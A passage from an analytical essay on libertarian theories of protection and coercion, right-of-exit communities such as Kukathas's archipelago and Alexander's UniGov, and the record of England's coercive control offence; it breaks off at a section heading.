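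Roy Childs, another libertarian anarchist, argued in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back* (1977) that the steps could just as well run in reverse, from the minimal state back to anarchy. Suppose each client of a minimal state pays $500 a year for their own protection and another $30 to compensate the independents. A new company then copies the state's courts and rules of evidence exactly. The state may not forbid this, because its only reason for banning independents was that their methods were unreliable. The new company hasn't banned anybody, so it owes no compensation and charges only $500.

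If half of the state's clients switch, the rest each have to pay $60 to cover the independents, and more of them leave. Eventually the state can't afford to cover independents and stops being a minimal state. As its rival grows, the state also loses its monopoly and becomes one company among several, though nobody has violated anyone's rights.

Nozick could reply that the new company's clients also benefit from the ban on Ruth's method and should share the cost. Cofone (2013), in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, answers Childs in a related way, by treating security as a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. This is a good economic argument for a state, but it abandons much of what made Nozick's derivation distinctive, because he wanted to satisfy people who think rights come before efficiency.

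Nozick could also reply that the stronger company will win any dispute, so clients will go back to it. But this reply holds only if the companies fight. If they agree on a court of appeal, the smaller company's clients lose little by staying. Nozick would count the two companies as parts of a single system, but it would be a system of competing firms that any client could leave, which is close to what Rothbard wanted.

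Childs's story assumes that the state will admit that its rival's methods are as good as its own. A state about to lose half its income has a strong incentive to find fault with them, and it is the one judging them. This makes the backward steps less likely in practice, but it hardly helps Nozick, because a state that survived this way would be violating its rival's rights.

### Whether enforcing property is coercion

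Nozick and Rothbard disagree about who should provide protection, but they agree that protectors should stop force, theft and fraud. Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, had argued half a century earlier that such protection already involves a great deal of coercion. *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (Hale, 1923) considers people who own almost nothing and need to eat. No law orders them to work for anyone, but the state will intervene if they take food that belongs to somebody else. They can't grow their own, because in a settled country the land belongs to somebody too. So they need wages, and they have to accept an employer's terms to get them. They accept partly because the state threatens to keep them away from everything they don't own.

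Hale thought that this pressure runs in both directions, since workers can threaten to withhold their labour, and that the law affects each side's bargaining power. He didn't think all coercion was wrong, but he argued that a state that merely protects property already helps decide who can coerce whom. He later repeated in *Bargaining, Duress, and Economic Liberty* that freedom of contract involves more coercion, and a larger role for government and law, than people generally realise.

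The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, one of Nozick's best-known critics, continued the argument. If a man tries to pitch a tent in a stranger's large garden, the police will remove him, so he isn't free to camp there. A libertarian might say that this takes away none of his freedom because he never had a right to use the garden. Cohen replied that by the same reasoning a justly convicted murderer doesn't lose his freedom when he goes to prison, which is absurd.

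Libertarians respond that force used to defend a right differs in kind from force used to violate one. An owner who throws out a burglar is not an aggressor, even if he uses as much force as a burglar who throws out an owner. In a critique of the economist Friedrich Hayek, republished by Mises Daily, Rothbard complained that Hayek had stretched the word "coercion" to cover a nagging wife, even though her husband is free to leave her and nagging is nothing like physical violence. A libertarian can likewise deny that a hard bargain over wages is coercion, since the worker may refuse it.

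Rothbard's distinction is a good answer to anyone who calls every unpleasant choice coercion. It is less effective against Hale and Cohen, because their examples end with police physically removing somebody. That force is defensive only if the owner is entitled to the food or the garden, so the libertarian reply needs a convincing theory of property. The enforcer needs one too, because it cannot apply the minimal state's ban on theft without knowing who owns what, and why.

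### Anarchy in the laboratory

A few economists have used small games to see what people do without an enforcer. Powell and Wilson (2008), in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, created a state of nature in the laboratory because there is little historical evidence about real ones. They measured how efficiently people used their resources and examined the economist James Buchanan's conjecture that everyone would agree to a social contract against theft. They ran eight sessions in which the subjects couldn't talk to one another.

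Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012) adapted this design in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* to study Nozick's protective associations. They ran twelve sessions, each with six undergraduates from George Mason University, for a total of 72 subjects. Subjects started with between 19 and 29 units of a fictitious good, depending on their score in a short quiz, so that they would feel they had earned them. Each unit made $0.00077 a second while its owner left it in production. Owners could also move units into offence, to steal from others, or into defence, but these units earned nothing. Someone who kept the average 24 units in production for the full 40-minute session, and lost none, would make $44.35.

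Subjects could form groups in only six of the twelve sessions. Group members pooled their defence automatically and could lend one another their offence. The probability that an attack succeeded was the attacker's offence divided by the sum of the attacker's offence and the target's defence. With 6 units of offence against 5 of defence, this is 6/11, or about 55%. If the target joins two others who each have 5 units of defence, the probability falls to 6/21, or about 29%. Every session had a public chat room, and groups also had private ones.

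Smith and colleagues expected groups to make the sessions more peaceful. They measured this by the average share of all units in production:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With groups | 22.7% | 34.4% | 17.6% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 51.4% | 27.7% |
| Without groups | 60.6% | 88.2% | 11.6% | 14.7% | 13.7% | 21.8% | 35.1% |

Their test found no evidence that groups helped (p = 0.59). Average production was higher without groups, but two unusually peaceful sessions account for the difference, so it doesn't show that groups did harm. In the median session, about 25% of units were in production with groups and 18% without. With only six sessions of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Subjects earned an average of $14.50, excluding a $7 show-up fee, so they missed most of the possible gains.

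Smith and colleagues had also expected everyone to end up in a single group, but this usually didn't happen. In session 3, all six subjects joined one group but kept robbing one another and then split up. In session 2, two rival groups of three agreed to a truce without merging. Session 6 came closest to Nozick's story. One subject invited the others into an alliance, they all eventually joined, and by the end every unit was in production. But they seem to have stopped fighting because someone persuaded them to, and two of the sessions without groups reached full cooperation in the same way.

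Talking didn't reliably help either. The six sessions where people could talk but not form groups were no more efficient overall than Powell and Wilson's eight silent sessions (p = 0.84), whose efficiencies all fell between 11.6% and 88.2%. Groups may even have distracted people from the common problem. In all six sessions without groups, somebody proposed that everyone stop fighting, but this happened in only three of the six sessions with groups. Subjects who could form groups also said "they" and "them" about 10 times per session, compared with 2 for those who couldn't. Smith and colleagues suggest that groups encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* likewise found, in a related experiment, that optional forms of private protection tended to make outcomes worse on average.

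The most peaceful session, with 88.2% of its units in production, had no groups but many rules. Subjects agreed to return what they had stolen, though some complained that it was hard to tell who owed what when everyone had stolen from everyone else. One subject had kept some units in defence, where they couldn't hurt anyone. Another still asked this person to take them down, and a third warned against being "against everyone else". The first subject eventually gave in.

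These results count against the idea that people who can pool their strength will reliably make peace. They can't show whether the dominant company has a right to ban Ruth's method, and they provide little evidence about the later steps of Nozick's derivation. The groups had no courts and couldn't expel members. The instructions prohibited threats and discussion of side payments, both of which a protection company might find useful. Nozick also assumed that most companies would try in good faith to respect people's rights, whereas these students could rob strangers anonymously for money.

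The game also left out the main reason for the company's ban, since everybody could see who had stolen from whom. A closer test would hide the thefts and let subjects pay a protector to identify and punish the thieves. Researchers could then measure how often the protector punished the wrong person, and whether it treated rival protectors fairly when it had the power to ban them.

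## Communities that anyone may leave

Weingast's merchants restrained a greedy town by moving to another one. Several writers have wanted to build a whole society around that freedom to move. People would form communities with whatever rules they liked, however strict, and everyone would have a *right of exit*, a protected freedom to leave a community and its rules. This is attractive because an enforcer wouldn't have to judge how people live. It could allow both a silent monastery and a nudist colony, since anyone who disliked either could leave.

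It is hard to say when somebody is able to leave. An unlocked gate might be enough, or she might also need to know what is outside and have the bus fare. The more she needs in order to leave, the more the enforcer has to do inside the community.

### Three designs

Nozick presented his version in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He listed several dozen people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and Hugh Hefner, and asked whether one way of life could be best for all of them. He thought it obviously couldn't, so he looked for a society in which people could try many.

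He started with an imaginary case in which anyone can create a world, along with all the people in it, by imagining it. Those people can do the same, and they can leave for any world that will accept them. A man who imagines a thousand servants will soon be alone, because they will leave for better worlds. The worlds that last are the ones whose inhabitants can't find a better one that will accept them. Nobody can exploit people for long, because other worlds will compete for them.

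Nozick thought the closest real equivalent would be a minimal state containing many voluntary communities. The state couldn't ban pornography or make everyone share their income, but a community could impose both rules on members who had agreed to them. A central authority would settle disputes between communities and stop them from invading one another. Nozick knew leaving is harder in reality than in imagination, because moving is expensive and a community may keep its members ignorant of the alternatives. He wrote that children must somehow learn what other communities exist, but he didn't say who should teach them. He also believed a free system would let an adult sell himself into slavery, so people could apparently sign away their right to leave.

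The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives central authority a smaller role. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares a free society to a sea dotted with islands. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that each island is an association that sets and enforces its own rules, and members who won't comply leave or are thrown out. The sea is liberal because people can move between the islands, even if life on some of them is illiberal.

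Kukathas argues from conscience, which he considers the most important human motive. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) explains that he objects to making anyone live in a way they can't in good conscience accept. Some people reject freedom and equality on grounds of conscience, so a state that imposes those values on a patriarchal sect wrongs the sect's members. The sect has to tolerate its neighbours and may not enslave or physically coerce anyone, but its members' protection from its customs is their right to leave, not any outside authority. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) quotes Kukathas as calling this right inalienable and the individual's only fundamental right, so, unlike Nozick's slave, nobody could sell it.

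It is less clear who would use force to free someone if a sect locked them in. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that Kukathas sympathises with some forms of anarchism but doesn't rule out every role for the state.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the job to a government in his essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In the essay, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and offers a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservatives set up towns that ban sexual deviancy, social justice activists set up towns that ban slurs, and dieters set up one where nobody may leave an open box of donuts in the doctors' lounge.

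Alexander wanted a way out of the endless argument over which harms a government may stop. A government that may stop only violence and theft can't restrict tobacco advertising, even if it leads people to smoke. But if the government may also stop indirect harms, every faction will claim that its opponents' habits damage society. Separate communities would let each faction live by its own rules without imposing them on everyone else. The wizard sets up a united government, called UniGov, to keep the communities separate.

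### What UniGov has to do

Alexander writes that UniGov does "very very little", apart from its work on children and taxes. Every community contributes to an army, whose only job he says is to defeat anyone who invades another community. UniGov also stops harm that crosses borders, such as carbon emissions that warm the whole planet. If a community refuses to cut its emissions, UniGov sends in the army, which is inconsistent with his earlier description of the army's only job.

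UniGov also prevents what Alexander calls memetic contamination. Each community decides how much contact it wants with outside ideas, and nobody may force more on it. If a community has chosen to live without modern technology, for example, nobody may import televisions into it.

Alexander explains the right of exit by imagining a lesbian atheist whose parents belong to a conservative Christian community. She can walk to the nearest UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket, and fly to a place that suits her. If anyone blocks her way, threatens her family or coerces her in the slightest, UniGov burns the city and salts the fields.

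Alexander recognizes that the right to leave wouldn't help a child who is too young to know she has it, or who believes that leaving would make her evil. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing. Every child also takes a class from a UniGov representative, who describes the other communities and explains how to ask for a way out.

The last duty is tax. Some parents might move to a community with expensive public schools and leave once their children have grown up, so UniGov makes them pay extra tax after they go. Alexander worries that this could make the lesbian daughter subsidise the community that oppressed her, so he suggests she might pay the money to UniGov instead.

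Each of these duties requires information and power:

| Duty | What UniGov must know | What it must be able to do inside a community |
|---|---|---|
| Stop wars | Who is arming, and against whom | Collect contributions and defeat any attacker |
| Stop harm across borders | What each community emits and what damage this does elsewhere | Inspect factories and close them |
| Block unwanted media | What each community broadcasts or exports, and what every other community refuses | Shut down transmitters and search cargo |
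| Guarantee exit | Whether anyone is restraining or threatening people who want to go | Keep an embassy open, get people out and punish whoever stops them |
| Protect children | How every family treats and teaches its children | Put a teacher in front of every child and overrule parents |
| Tax people who move | Where people have lived, what services they used and why they left | Collect money from them in their new homes |

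*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a blog post that praises the design, describes UniGov's mandate as ensuring that every society respects the right of exit. That is one row of the table, and enforcing some of the others intrudes much further into people's lives. UniGov can watch for armies and pollution largely from outside a society, but to protect children it has to know what happens to them inside it.

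Two of the duties also conflict. A community may refuse all contact with outside ideas, yet UniGov sends someone to teach its children about them. Alexander presumably puts the children's interests first, but then communities don't decide how much they hear from the rest of the world. UniGov also decides what counts as a "non-brainwashed view", and it always lists its own capital first among the places a child could go.

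The tax causes a milder conflict, because it makes leaving more expensive. UniGov also has to work out whether someone left to avoid paying for schools or because she was miserable. If UniGov keeps the money, it gains whenever it decides that she left to avoid paying.

Alexander is presumably joking about salting the fields, but if UniGov threatened a whole city, it would not need to find out who stopped the daughter from leaving. As in the farmers' game, a harsh penalty can make up for poor surveillance, though here the penalty would harm other people's daughters.

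### A seventeen-year-old in a closed sect

Hannah is seventeen and lives with 500 other members of a religious sect in a remote valley. No wall or guard keeps her there, but she has never heard of life outside, so it has never occurred to her to leave.

On Kukathas's view, Hannah is already free. His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a traditional village who has no wish to live anywhere else and may not know that she could. He counts her as free because nobody would stop her from leaving and she hasn't rejected her life. An enforcer that applied his view would intervene in Hannah's valley only if someone used force.

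Baccarini and Perhat reply with the example of Meliha, who lives in a community much like Fatima's but finds its values outrageous. Her husband makes every decision more important than what to cook for dinner. She stays only because she doesn't know that there is anywhere else to live. Nobody coerces her to stay, but she lives in a way that her conscience rejects, which the right of exit was supposed to prevent.

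If Hannah might be like Meliha, someone has to tell her about life outside. The elders could, but they might tell her that everyone out there is starving. Baccarini and Perhat make a comparison with a judge who convicts a man in good faith after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. They think the verdict reflects the agency's conscience and not hers. Hannah therefore needs an honest account from someone the elders don't control.

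The teacher can't visit only Hannah, because nobody knows in advance which children will be unhappy at seventeen. If the sect has 200 children and five of them will eventually want to leave, the teacher has to see all 200. The parents of the other 195 may reasonably feel that the government is trying to talk their children out of their religion. Someone also has to keep a register of births, or the elders could hide a few children from the teacher.

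Hannah now knows that she can leave, but she may not speak the language of the nearest town or know how to earn a living there. Meliha would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, she wouldn't know how to cope when she arrived. A leaflet can't fix this, because Hannah needed years of schooling that began long before she thought of leaving, and the enforcer had to make sure she got it.

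Courts, parents and officials have disagreed over how much schooling is enough. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until sixteen. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, objected that the Court had considered the parents' religious freedom without finding out what most of the children wanted.

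Kukathas could say that every choice has drawbacks and that a group needn't remove them. If an employer raises a woman's pay, she loses more by quitting, but nobody thinks the employer has wronged her. Baccarini and Perhat answer that Meliha's case is different because her community's own practices have left her with only miserable prospects outside it.

Suppose that life outside is worth 10 to everyone and that people leave if life inside is worth less than 10 minus the hardship of leaving. For a man with a trade and some savings, that hardship might be 2, so the sect has to give him a life worth at least 8 to keep him. If it is 7 for Hannah, the sect can keep her with a life worth only 3. Unlike an employer who keeps someone by raising their pay, a sect that withholds schooling keeps her by making leaving worse, which also allows it to treat her worse if she stays. If she has never heard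 of the outside, she might stay even if her life inside is worth nothing.

Hannah also needs money to leave. Some groups, such as the Hutterites, hold their property in common. Two members expelled from a Hutterite colony in Canada sued for a share of its assets, but to protect the group's religious autonomy, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim in 1970. An enforcer could make such groups pay people who leave. But if Hannah's sect of roughly 500 members owned land worth $5 million, each member's share would be about $10,000, and the sect might have to sell fields whenever a few families left. If outsiders paid instead, the enforcer would have to tax them.

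Then Hannah needs a place to go. Her right to leave one community doesn't oblige any other to let her in, and Alexander's communities may turn people away. His solution is the capital, which has to accept everyone. Somebody there will have to find her a bed and a job, and perhaps a guardian, since she is seventeen.

Alexander sets no minimum age for asking to leave. A nine-year-old who has quarrelled with her mother could ask, and so could one whose father beats her. UniGov can't tell them apart without investigating their families.

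Hannah's parents might also say they will never speak to her again if she leaves. On Wertheimer's account, this is coercive only if they owe her their company and losing it would leave her no reasonable choice. Kukathas's freedom of association includes the freedom to avoid people, so he would let them cut her off. If Alexander means what he writes about the slightest coercion, UniGov has to concern itself with what parents say to their children at home.

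Some of this help requires very little reach, since an enforcer can run hostels and hand out grants in its own city without knowing anything about the valley. But information and schooling must reach Hannah before she thinks of leaving, so they must reach every child in every community. A guarantee of exit could cover only the help offered in the city, but then it would mainly benefit people who already know enough to get there.

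### Okin's objection and Kukathas's answer

Hannah would probably find it easier to leave if she were a boy. Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that women in many cultural and religious groups have the same formal right to leave as men, and often more reason to use it, but are much less able to do so. Girls often get less schooling than their brothers. They may marry young, to men their parents chose, under rules that make it hard for a wife to divorce. They also grow up learning to defer to others, which makes it harder to imagine leaving.

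Okin thought this also hurts women who stay. Leaders have to listen to members they might lose. In the example above, the man with a trade can bargain for a life worth 8, while Hannah has almost nothing to bargain with. Men will therefore have more say over the group's rules, and the rules will probably keep favouring them. Many women also want to stay with their families and their religion, but on fairer terms, so a ticket to another island does little for them.

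Schools and grants may not be able to remove some obstacles to leaving. Fagan distinguishes three ways a culture can hold someone back. It can forbid what she wants to do, attach a heavy penalty to it, such as banishment, or shape her so deeply that leaving would mean becoming a different person. He thinks defenders of exit have mostly ignored the third.

His evidence is Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. Dutch law allowed these women to divorce, but they had generally grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally. Their religion also forbade divorce and remarriage, and their parents would share the disgrace if they came home. One woman described her culture as "like blood coursing through every vein in my body".

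Fagan doesn't claim that nobody in this position can leave, and he notes that the woman's own words show she could criticise her upbringing. The example also can't show how common such cases are. But these women lived in a rich country with public schools and legal divorce, so they already had much of what UniGov would offer. An enforcer could make leaving equally easy for everyone only by changing how parents raise their daughters, which would amount to remaking the culture.

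In *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Okin, Kukathas (2001) agrees with her that some groups harm women and that tolerating those groups conflicts with feminism. He also defends her against the charge of cultural imperialism, since many non-Western women make the same complaints about their own traditions. But he would still put toleration first. Baccarini and Perhat quote his admission that his liberal order could include female genital mutilation and would leave children "at the mercy of their groups".

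Kukathas accepts this because he thinks a power able to rescue these people would be a greater danger. It would have to be able to enter any community, decide which of its customs are intolerable and overrule its leaders. It would act on its own moral views, which might be worse than the community's. Kukathas begins his lecture with a passage from Chinua Achebe's novel *Things Fall Apart*, in which villagers hear rumours that the white men have built a court to protect converts to their religion and have already hanged a man. In the novel, protecting people who had left the old religion was an early step in colonial rule.

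Kukathas mentions that Australians once commonly thought indigenous peoples should die out or be "bred out". For much of the twentieth century, Australian officials had the power that a rescuer would need, and they used it to destroy Aboriginal families by taking their children, often claiming that this was for the children's own good.

This is a good reason not to give anyone a general power to judge customs, but a weaker argument against a short list of prohibitions. Many countries punish people who cut girls' genitals but leave their communities free to worship and marry as before. Kukathas is also weighing abuses that a rescuer might commit against abuses that some groups already commit. Many small tyrannies may be safer overall than a single large one, but that doesn't help a girl who can't leave the small one she lives in.

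Kukathas also can't do without an enforcer. If Hannah's elders put a guard on the road, they violate her right to leave, the only right he calls inalienable, and someone has to be strong enough to remove the guard. Baccarini and Perhat ask why a group's freedom of conscience should stop there. If the elders may keep Hannah ignorant because their consciences demand it, they might also feel bound to lock her in, or to march into the next valley and stop their neighbours from sinning. Kukathas forbids the first to protect exit and the second to protect toleration. But he based exit and toleration on respect for conscience, so he needs some further reason for overriding the elders' consciences and not Hannah's.

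The philosopher Michael Otsuka tried to keep the archipelago while ensuring that people could leave its communities. In his version, communities may be theocratic or unequal, but they have to educate children well enough to choose among societies and to live decently elsewhere. The existence of separate communities also mustn't create or preserve unequal opportunities for welfare. Otsuka admits that these duties could threaten the survival of some communities.

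Baccarini and Perhat think this makes his archipelago unstable. If good schools would empty the valley within a generation, the elders will refuse to provide them out of sincere loyalty to their religion, and somebody outside will have to make them comply. But a central power that can do this looks much like an ordinary liberal state, which also lets people join strict religious communities. Baccarini and Perhat therefore prefer the liberal state.

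They seem right that the two designs end up close together. Their own choice brings back the problem that worried Kukathas, since a liberal state also has power over everyone. They concede that abuses in Hungary and Poland show that constitutional protections can fail. They answer that officials who abuse their power in a liberal state break its founding principles, and that the state has institutions that can act against them on that basis. Hannah's elders, by contrast, break no principle of their own by keeping her ignorant.

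### Why so few people leave

A reader of Alexander's blog complained in the LessWrong post *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* that the essay was both wrong and one of the posts that defined the blog. Alexander had already raised serious doubts himself. Americans can cheaply get a passport and go to almost any country that will have them. Canada is next door, about as rich and English-speaking, and it has policies that many Americans say they prefer, yet hardly any of them move there. They can move between the fifty states even more easily, but few do so for political reasons. Alexander attributes this to friends, family, property and jobs, and asks what would happen if people had the right to leave and nobody used it.

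He concluded that the archipelago is useful as an ideal case but isn't a practical plan. He still recommended small steps toward it, especially through subcultures and online groups, which people can join and leave without moving house.

The writer Sarah Constantin has questioned whether leaving is the right thing to encourage. She argues that scale and network effects often make it better to stay in a large society and argue about its rules. For example, a city of a million people contains about 500 billion pairs who might trade, work together or marry. If the city split into ten isolated towns of 100,000, only about 50 billion of those pairs would remain. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, the city has ten patients and perhaps a specialist, but each town has only one patient. People who leave the city because they dislike a rule also lose these benefits of its size.

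Leaving can also weaken the people who stay. If five critics of Hannah's elders leave and she stays, she loses the five people most likely to support her. The threat of leaving may still help her, but only if the elders want her to stay. Alexander expects oppressive employers to improve when their workers can go to the factory down the road, but a sect that thinks dissenters are corrupting its children may be glad to see them go.

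Close communities may depend on making it hard to leave. A post on Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, compares several strategies for building a community. One is to imitate a medieval village inside a modern society by starting with a shared ethnicity or religion and keeping the barriers to exit very high. If such groups survive because leaving is hard, an enforcer that removes the barriers will cause some of them to dissolve.

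People can also lose their means of escape when nobody has used force or broken any rule. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association of white residents who refuse to be in the same room as one family and ostracise any white person who won't take part. Each member is only exercising the freedom to choose their company, but together they can create something like apartheid, and the family may have no practical way to escape it. An enforcer that protects only against force would allow this. To stop it, the enforcer would have to make people associate with neighbours they wanted to avoid, taking away the freedom that the archipelago exists to protect.

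### Leaving UniGov

Even if everyone could easily leave their community, they couldn't easily leave UniGov. All the communities in the archipelago answer to it, and beyond them Alexander mentions only a "barbaric outside world". If UniGov's teachers start slanting their lessons, for example, parents can't move their children to a competing UniGov. Alexander imagines that UniGov's citizens are intensely patriotic and mostly happy to pay its taxes, but he doesn't explain who chooses its leaders, who judges them or how anyone could dismiss them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier imagined an AI system in a position similar to UniGov's, as a kind of operating system on which communities would run.

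An anonymous upload comparing two versions of Alexander's essay suggests that an earlier draft had a less reassuring enforcer, though the draft may not be genuine. In that version, the communities' protector is the absolute ruler of a city-state that survived an apocalypse. The draft traces the idea to an online role-playing game in which Alexander had given himself "absolute power". Some disliked how much he shaped the story. A couple of the main players left, and the remaining activity gradually moved back to an older game.

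## Two British laws and how their use widened

UniGov exists only in an essay, so nobody knows how its duties would change once officials had to carry them out, but real laws have a record of such changes. Parliament passed the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (RIPA), which sets the rules for covert surveillance by public bodies, in 2000. In 2015 it made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in England and Wales. Officials applying these laws ended up looking closely at ordinary family life, though each law led them to do so in a different way.

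### Control without blows

The police used to treat domestic abuse mainly as a series of separate assaults. Evan Stark, an American sociologist, thought this missed most of the harm. In his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, he argued that many abusive men seldom injure their partners seriously. They take a woman's wages, cut her off from her friends, and make rules about what she wears and how long she may spend at the shops. An officer who looks at any single incident will see a quarrel or a minor assault, but after a few years of such incidents the woman may have almost no say in her own life.

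Stark therefore compared this kind of abuse to kidnapping and called it a crime against liberty. He thought the law shouldn't judge such abuse by the victim's physical injuries, just as people don't judge a kidnapping by the hostage's.

His argument also shows a limit of Nozick's account of coercion, which requires the coercer to communicate a threat. A man who has enforced his rules for years may no longer need to threaten his wife, because she already knows what will happen if she comes home late.

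British policy moved towards Stark's view before the criminal law did. In *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate relationship*, Burton and Soames trace the offence to March 2013, when the government redefined domestic violence to include patterns of controlling behaviour. The offence came into force on 29 December 2015.

### What the offence covers

Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, a person commits the offence if:

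1. they repeatedly or continuously behave towards someone in a controlling or coercive way;
2. the two of them are "personally connected";
3. the behaviour has a serious effect on the victim;
4. they know, or ought to know, that it will.

An effect is serious if the victim has feared violence at least twice, or if serious alarm or distress has substantially disrupted the victim's daily life. A person "ought to know" what a reasonable person with the same information would know. The maximum sentence is five years.

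Government guidance, quoted in the Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* (2021), defines "controlling" and "coercive", which section 76 leaves undefined. Controlling behaviour makes a person subordinate or dependent, for instance by isolating them or regulating their everyday life. Coercive behaviour is a pattern of assaults, threats, humiliation or intimidation that the abuser uses to harm, punish or frighten the victim.

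People have a defence if they believe they are acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour is reasonable. This might protect a man who hides the car keys from a wife with dementia. The defence is not available to anyone who makes the other person fear violence. Parents are also exempt in how they treat a child under 16 they are responsible for.

Pettit's kindly master, who never uses his power, would be innocent under this law. But the offence covers much more than Nozick's definition. The offender needn't make a specific demand or intend any harm. Because the offence requires a serious effect on the victim, two men could behave identically and only one be guilty, if the other's wife ignored his rules and was largely unaffected. Some researchers want Parliament to drop this requirement, as Scotland has done in its domestic abuse law. That would make cases easier to prove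 and criminalise more behaviour.

Parliament has already widened the offence once. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* originally covered couples whether or not they lived together, but former partners only if they still shared a home. Since 5 April 2023, the offence has applied to former partners, parents of the same child and relatives even if they live apart.

The law was changed because control often continues after a separation. A man may still empty a joint account or use visits to the children to tell their mother how to live. Leaving, the intended remedy in Kukathas's archipelago, doesn't end this. Surviving Economic Abuse's *Controlling or coercive behaviour legislation* describes the charity's campaign for the amendment and quotes a victim who found it "a huge relief". The Home Office had been more cautious. In its review, it found some support for the change among academics and practitioners,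 who said that the stalking and harassment laws didn't fit every case, but it called the evidence limited and asked the government to monitor the effects of any amendment.

### What happened to the numbers

The table shows the offence's first four years. Police figures run from April of the year shown to the following March, and the other figures cover calendar years. Prosecutions and convictions include only cases in which coercive control was the most serious charge.

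| Year | Offences recorded by police | Charges reaching court | Prosecutions | Convictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,246 | 198 | 155 | 59 |
| 2017 | 9,053 | 798 | 468 | about 230 |
| 2018 | 17,616 | 1,165 | 516 | 308 |
| 2019 | 24,856 | 1,170 | 584 | 305 |

The charges come from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crimes in England and Wales. According to the CPS's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*, the number of charges then rose to 1,347 in 2020, 1,758 in 2021, 2,424 in 2022, 3,729 in 2023 and 4,955 in 2024, with another 3,149 in the first half of 2025. The police recorded 56,123 offences in the year to March 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

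This thirteenfold rise partly reflects fuller data and a change in recording rules, so it doesn't measure any rise in abuse itself. Only 38 of the 43 police forces supplied data in the first year. Until 2018, officers who found both an assault and a pattern of control usually recorded just one of them, but the rules then changed to require both. The ONS thinks the police have also become better at recognising the offence.

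The extension to former partners probably added cases too, but the figures can't show how many. Charges rose by 54% in 2023, when the extension took effect, but they had already risen by 38% the year before.

Even the latest police figure probably covers only a small fraction of cases. A trial set of survey questions in 2017/18 suggested that between 572,000 and 774,000 adults under 60 had experienced coercive control in a year. The ONS didn't fully trust those questions, and it says its newer ones still don't match the legal definition well enough to give an estimate. But if the trial was even roughly right, the police were recording about one case in 25 or 30 at the end of the 2010s.

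Only 6% of the coercive control offences that police recorded in 2018/19 led to a charge, half the rate for domestic abuse in general. In 51% of cases the victim didn't support further action. In another 35% the victim did, but the police couldn't gather enough evidence. About half of the 2019 prosecutions ended in conviction, compared with three-quarters for violence against the person. Those who went to prison for coercive control got an average of 23.6 months, compared with roughly 13 for assault with injury. The courts take the offence seriously, but sentences may also be longer because only the worst cases reach sentencing.

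### Real victims and private quarrels

The best evidence that the law reaches people the old law missed is a 2019 study by the criminologist Charlotte Barlow and colleagues, described in the Home Office review. They examined the records of one English police force and found that 37% of its coercive-control crimes included no report of physical violence. Many of these victims would previously have had little they could report to the police.

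The same study suggests that officers were still looking mainly for injuries. Barlow and colleagues read 46 files on assaults causing actual bodily harm and found that officers had missed signs of coercive control in almost nine out of ten cases between partners. In one case that officers did record as coercive control, a woman had described isolation and economic abuse, but the investigation concentrated on photographing evidence of an attempted assault.

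The legal scholar Hamilton objected in 2019 that the offence invites the state into relationships whose balance of power shifts in many ways. She argued that because its boundaries are vague, individual officers decide what counts, and they will decide differently. Regional figures offer some support for this. In 2019/20, Lincolnshire Police recorded 197 offences per 100,000 people, while London's Metropolitan Police recorded 16. Differences in the amount of abuse or in victims' willingness to report it may explain part of this twelvefold gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it.

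The CPS gives examples of "small things" that can add up to a crime, including telling a partner how to dress, checking their phone, making them feel guilty about seeing their family and influencing their financial decisions. Many couples do some of these without anyone being afraid. To tell a bad marriage from a crime, an investigator has to know what happens between the couple week by week, such as who controls the money, who reads whose messages, and whether the wife stopped seeing her sister because she wanted to.

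Victims can't always supply this information. One woman whose abuser went to prison told the CPS that coercive control hadn't occurred to her, and that at first she thought he was looking out for her. So the CPS encourages prosecutors to build cases that don't rely only on the victim's testimony. This helps women who are too frightened to testify, but it also requires investigators to learn more about a couple from other sources, sometimes when neither partner wants them to.

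Police who misread a relationship can make things worse. In the Centre for Women's Justice's *New research reveals how a lack of understanding of domestic abuse* (May 2026), most of the participating women's services said they routinely dealt with female victims whom the authorities had treated as offenders. The centre is a campaigning charity and these services see the cases that go wrong, so this can't show how common the mistake is. But an enforcer can easily make this mistake when the only evidence is two people's accounts of their life together.

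On balance, the evidence supports the law's defenders more than Hamilton. About half of the people prosecuted for coercive control in 2018 were also charged with common assault, and over a fifth with actual bodily harm. If police were taking ordinary quarrels to court, one would expect more prosecutions for coercive control alone. Her objection is stronger against investigations than against convictions, because police may read an innocent man's messages and question his friends before dropping the case.

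### Watching a family in Poole

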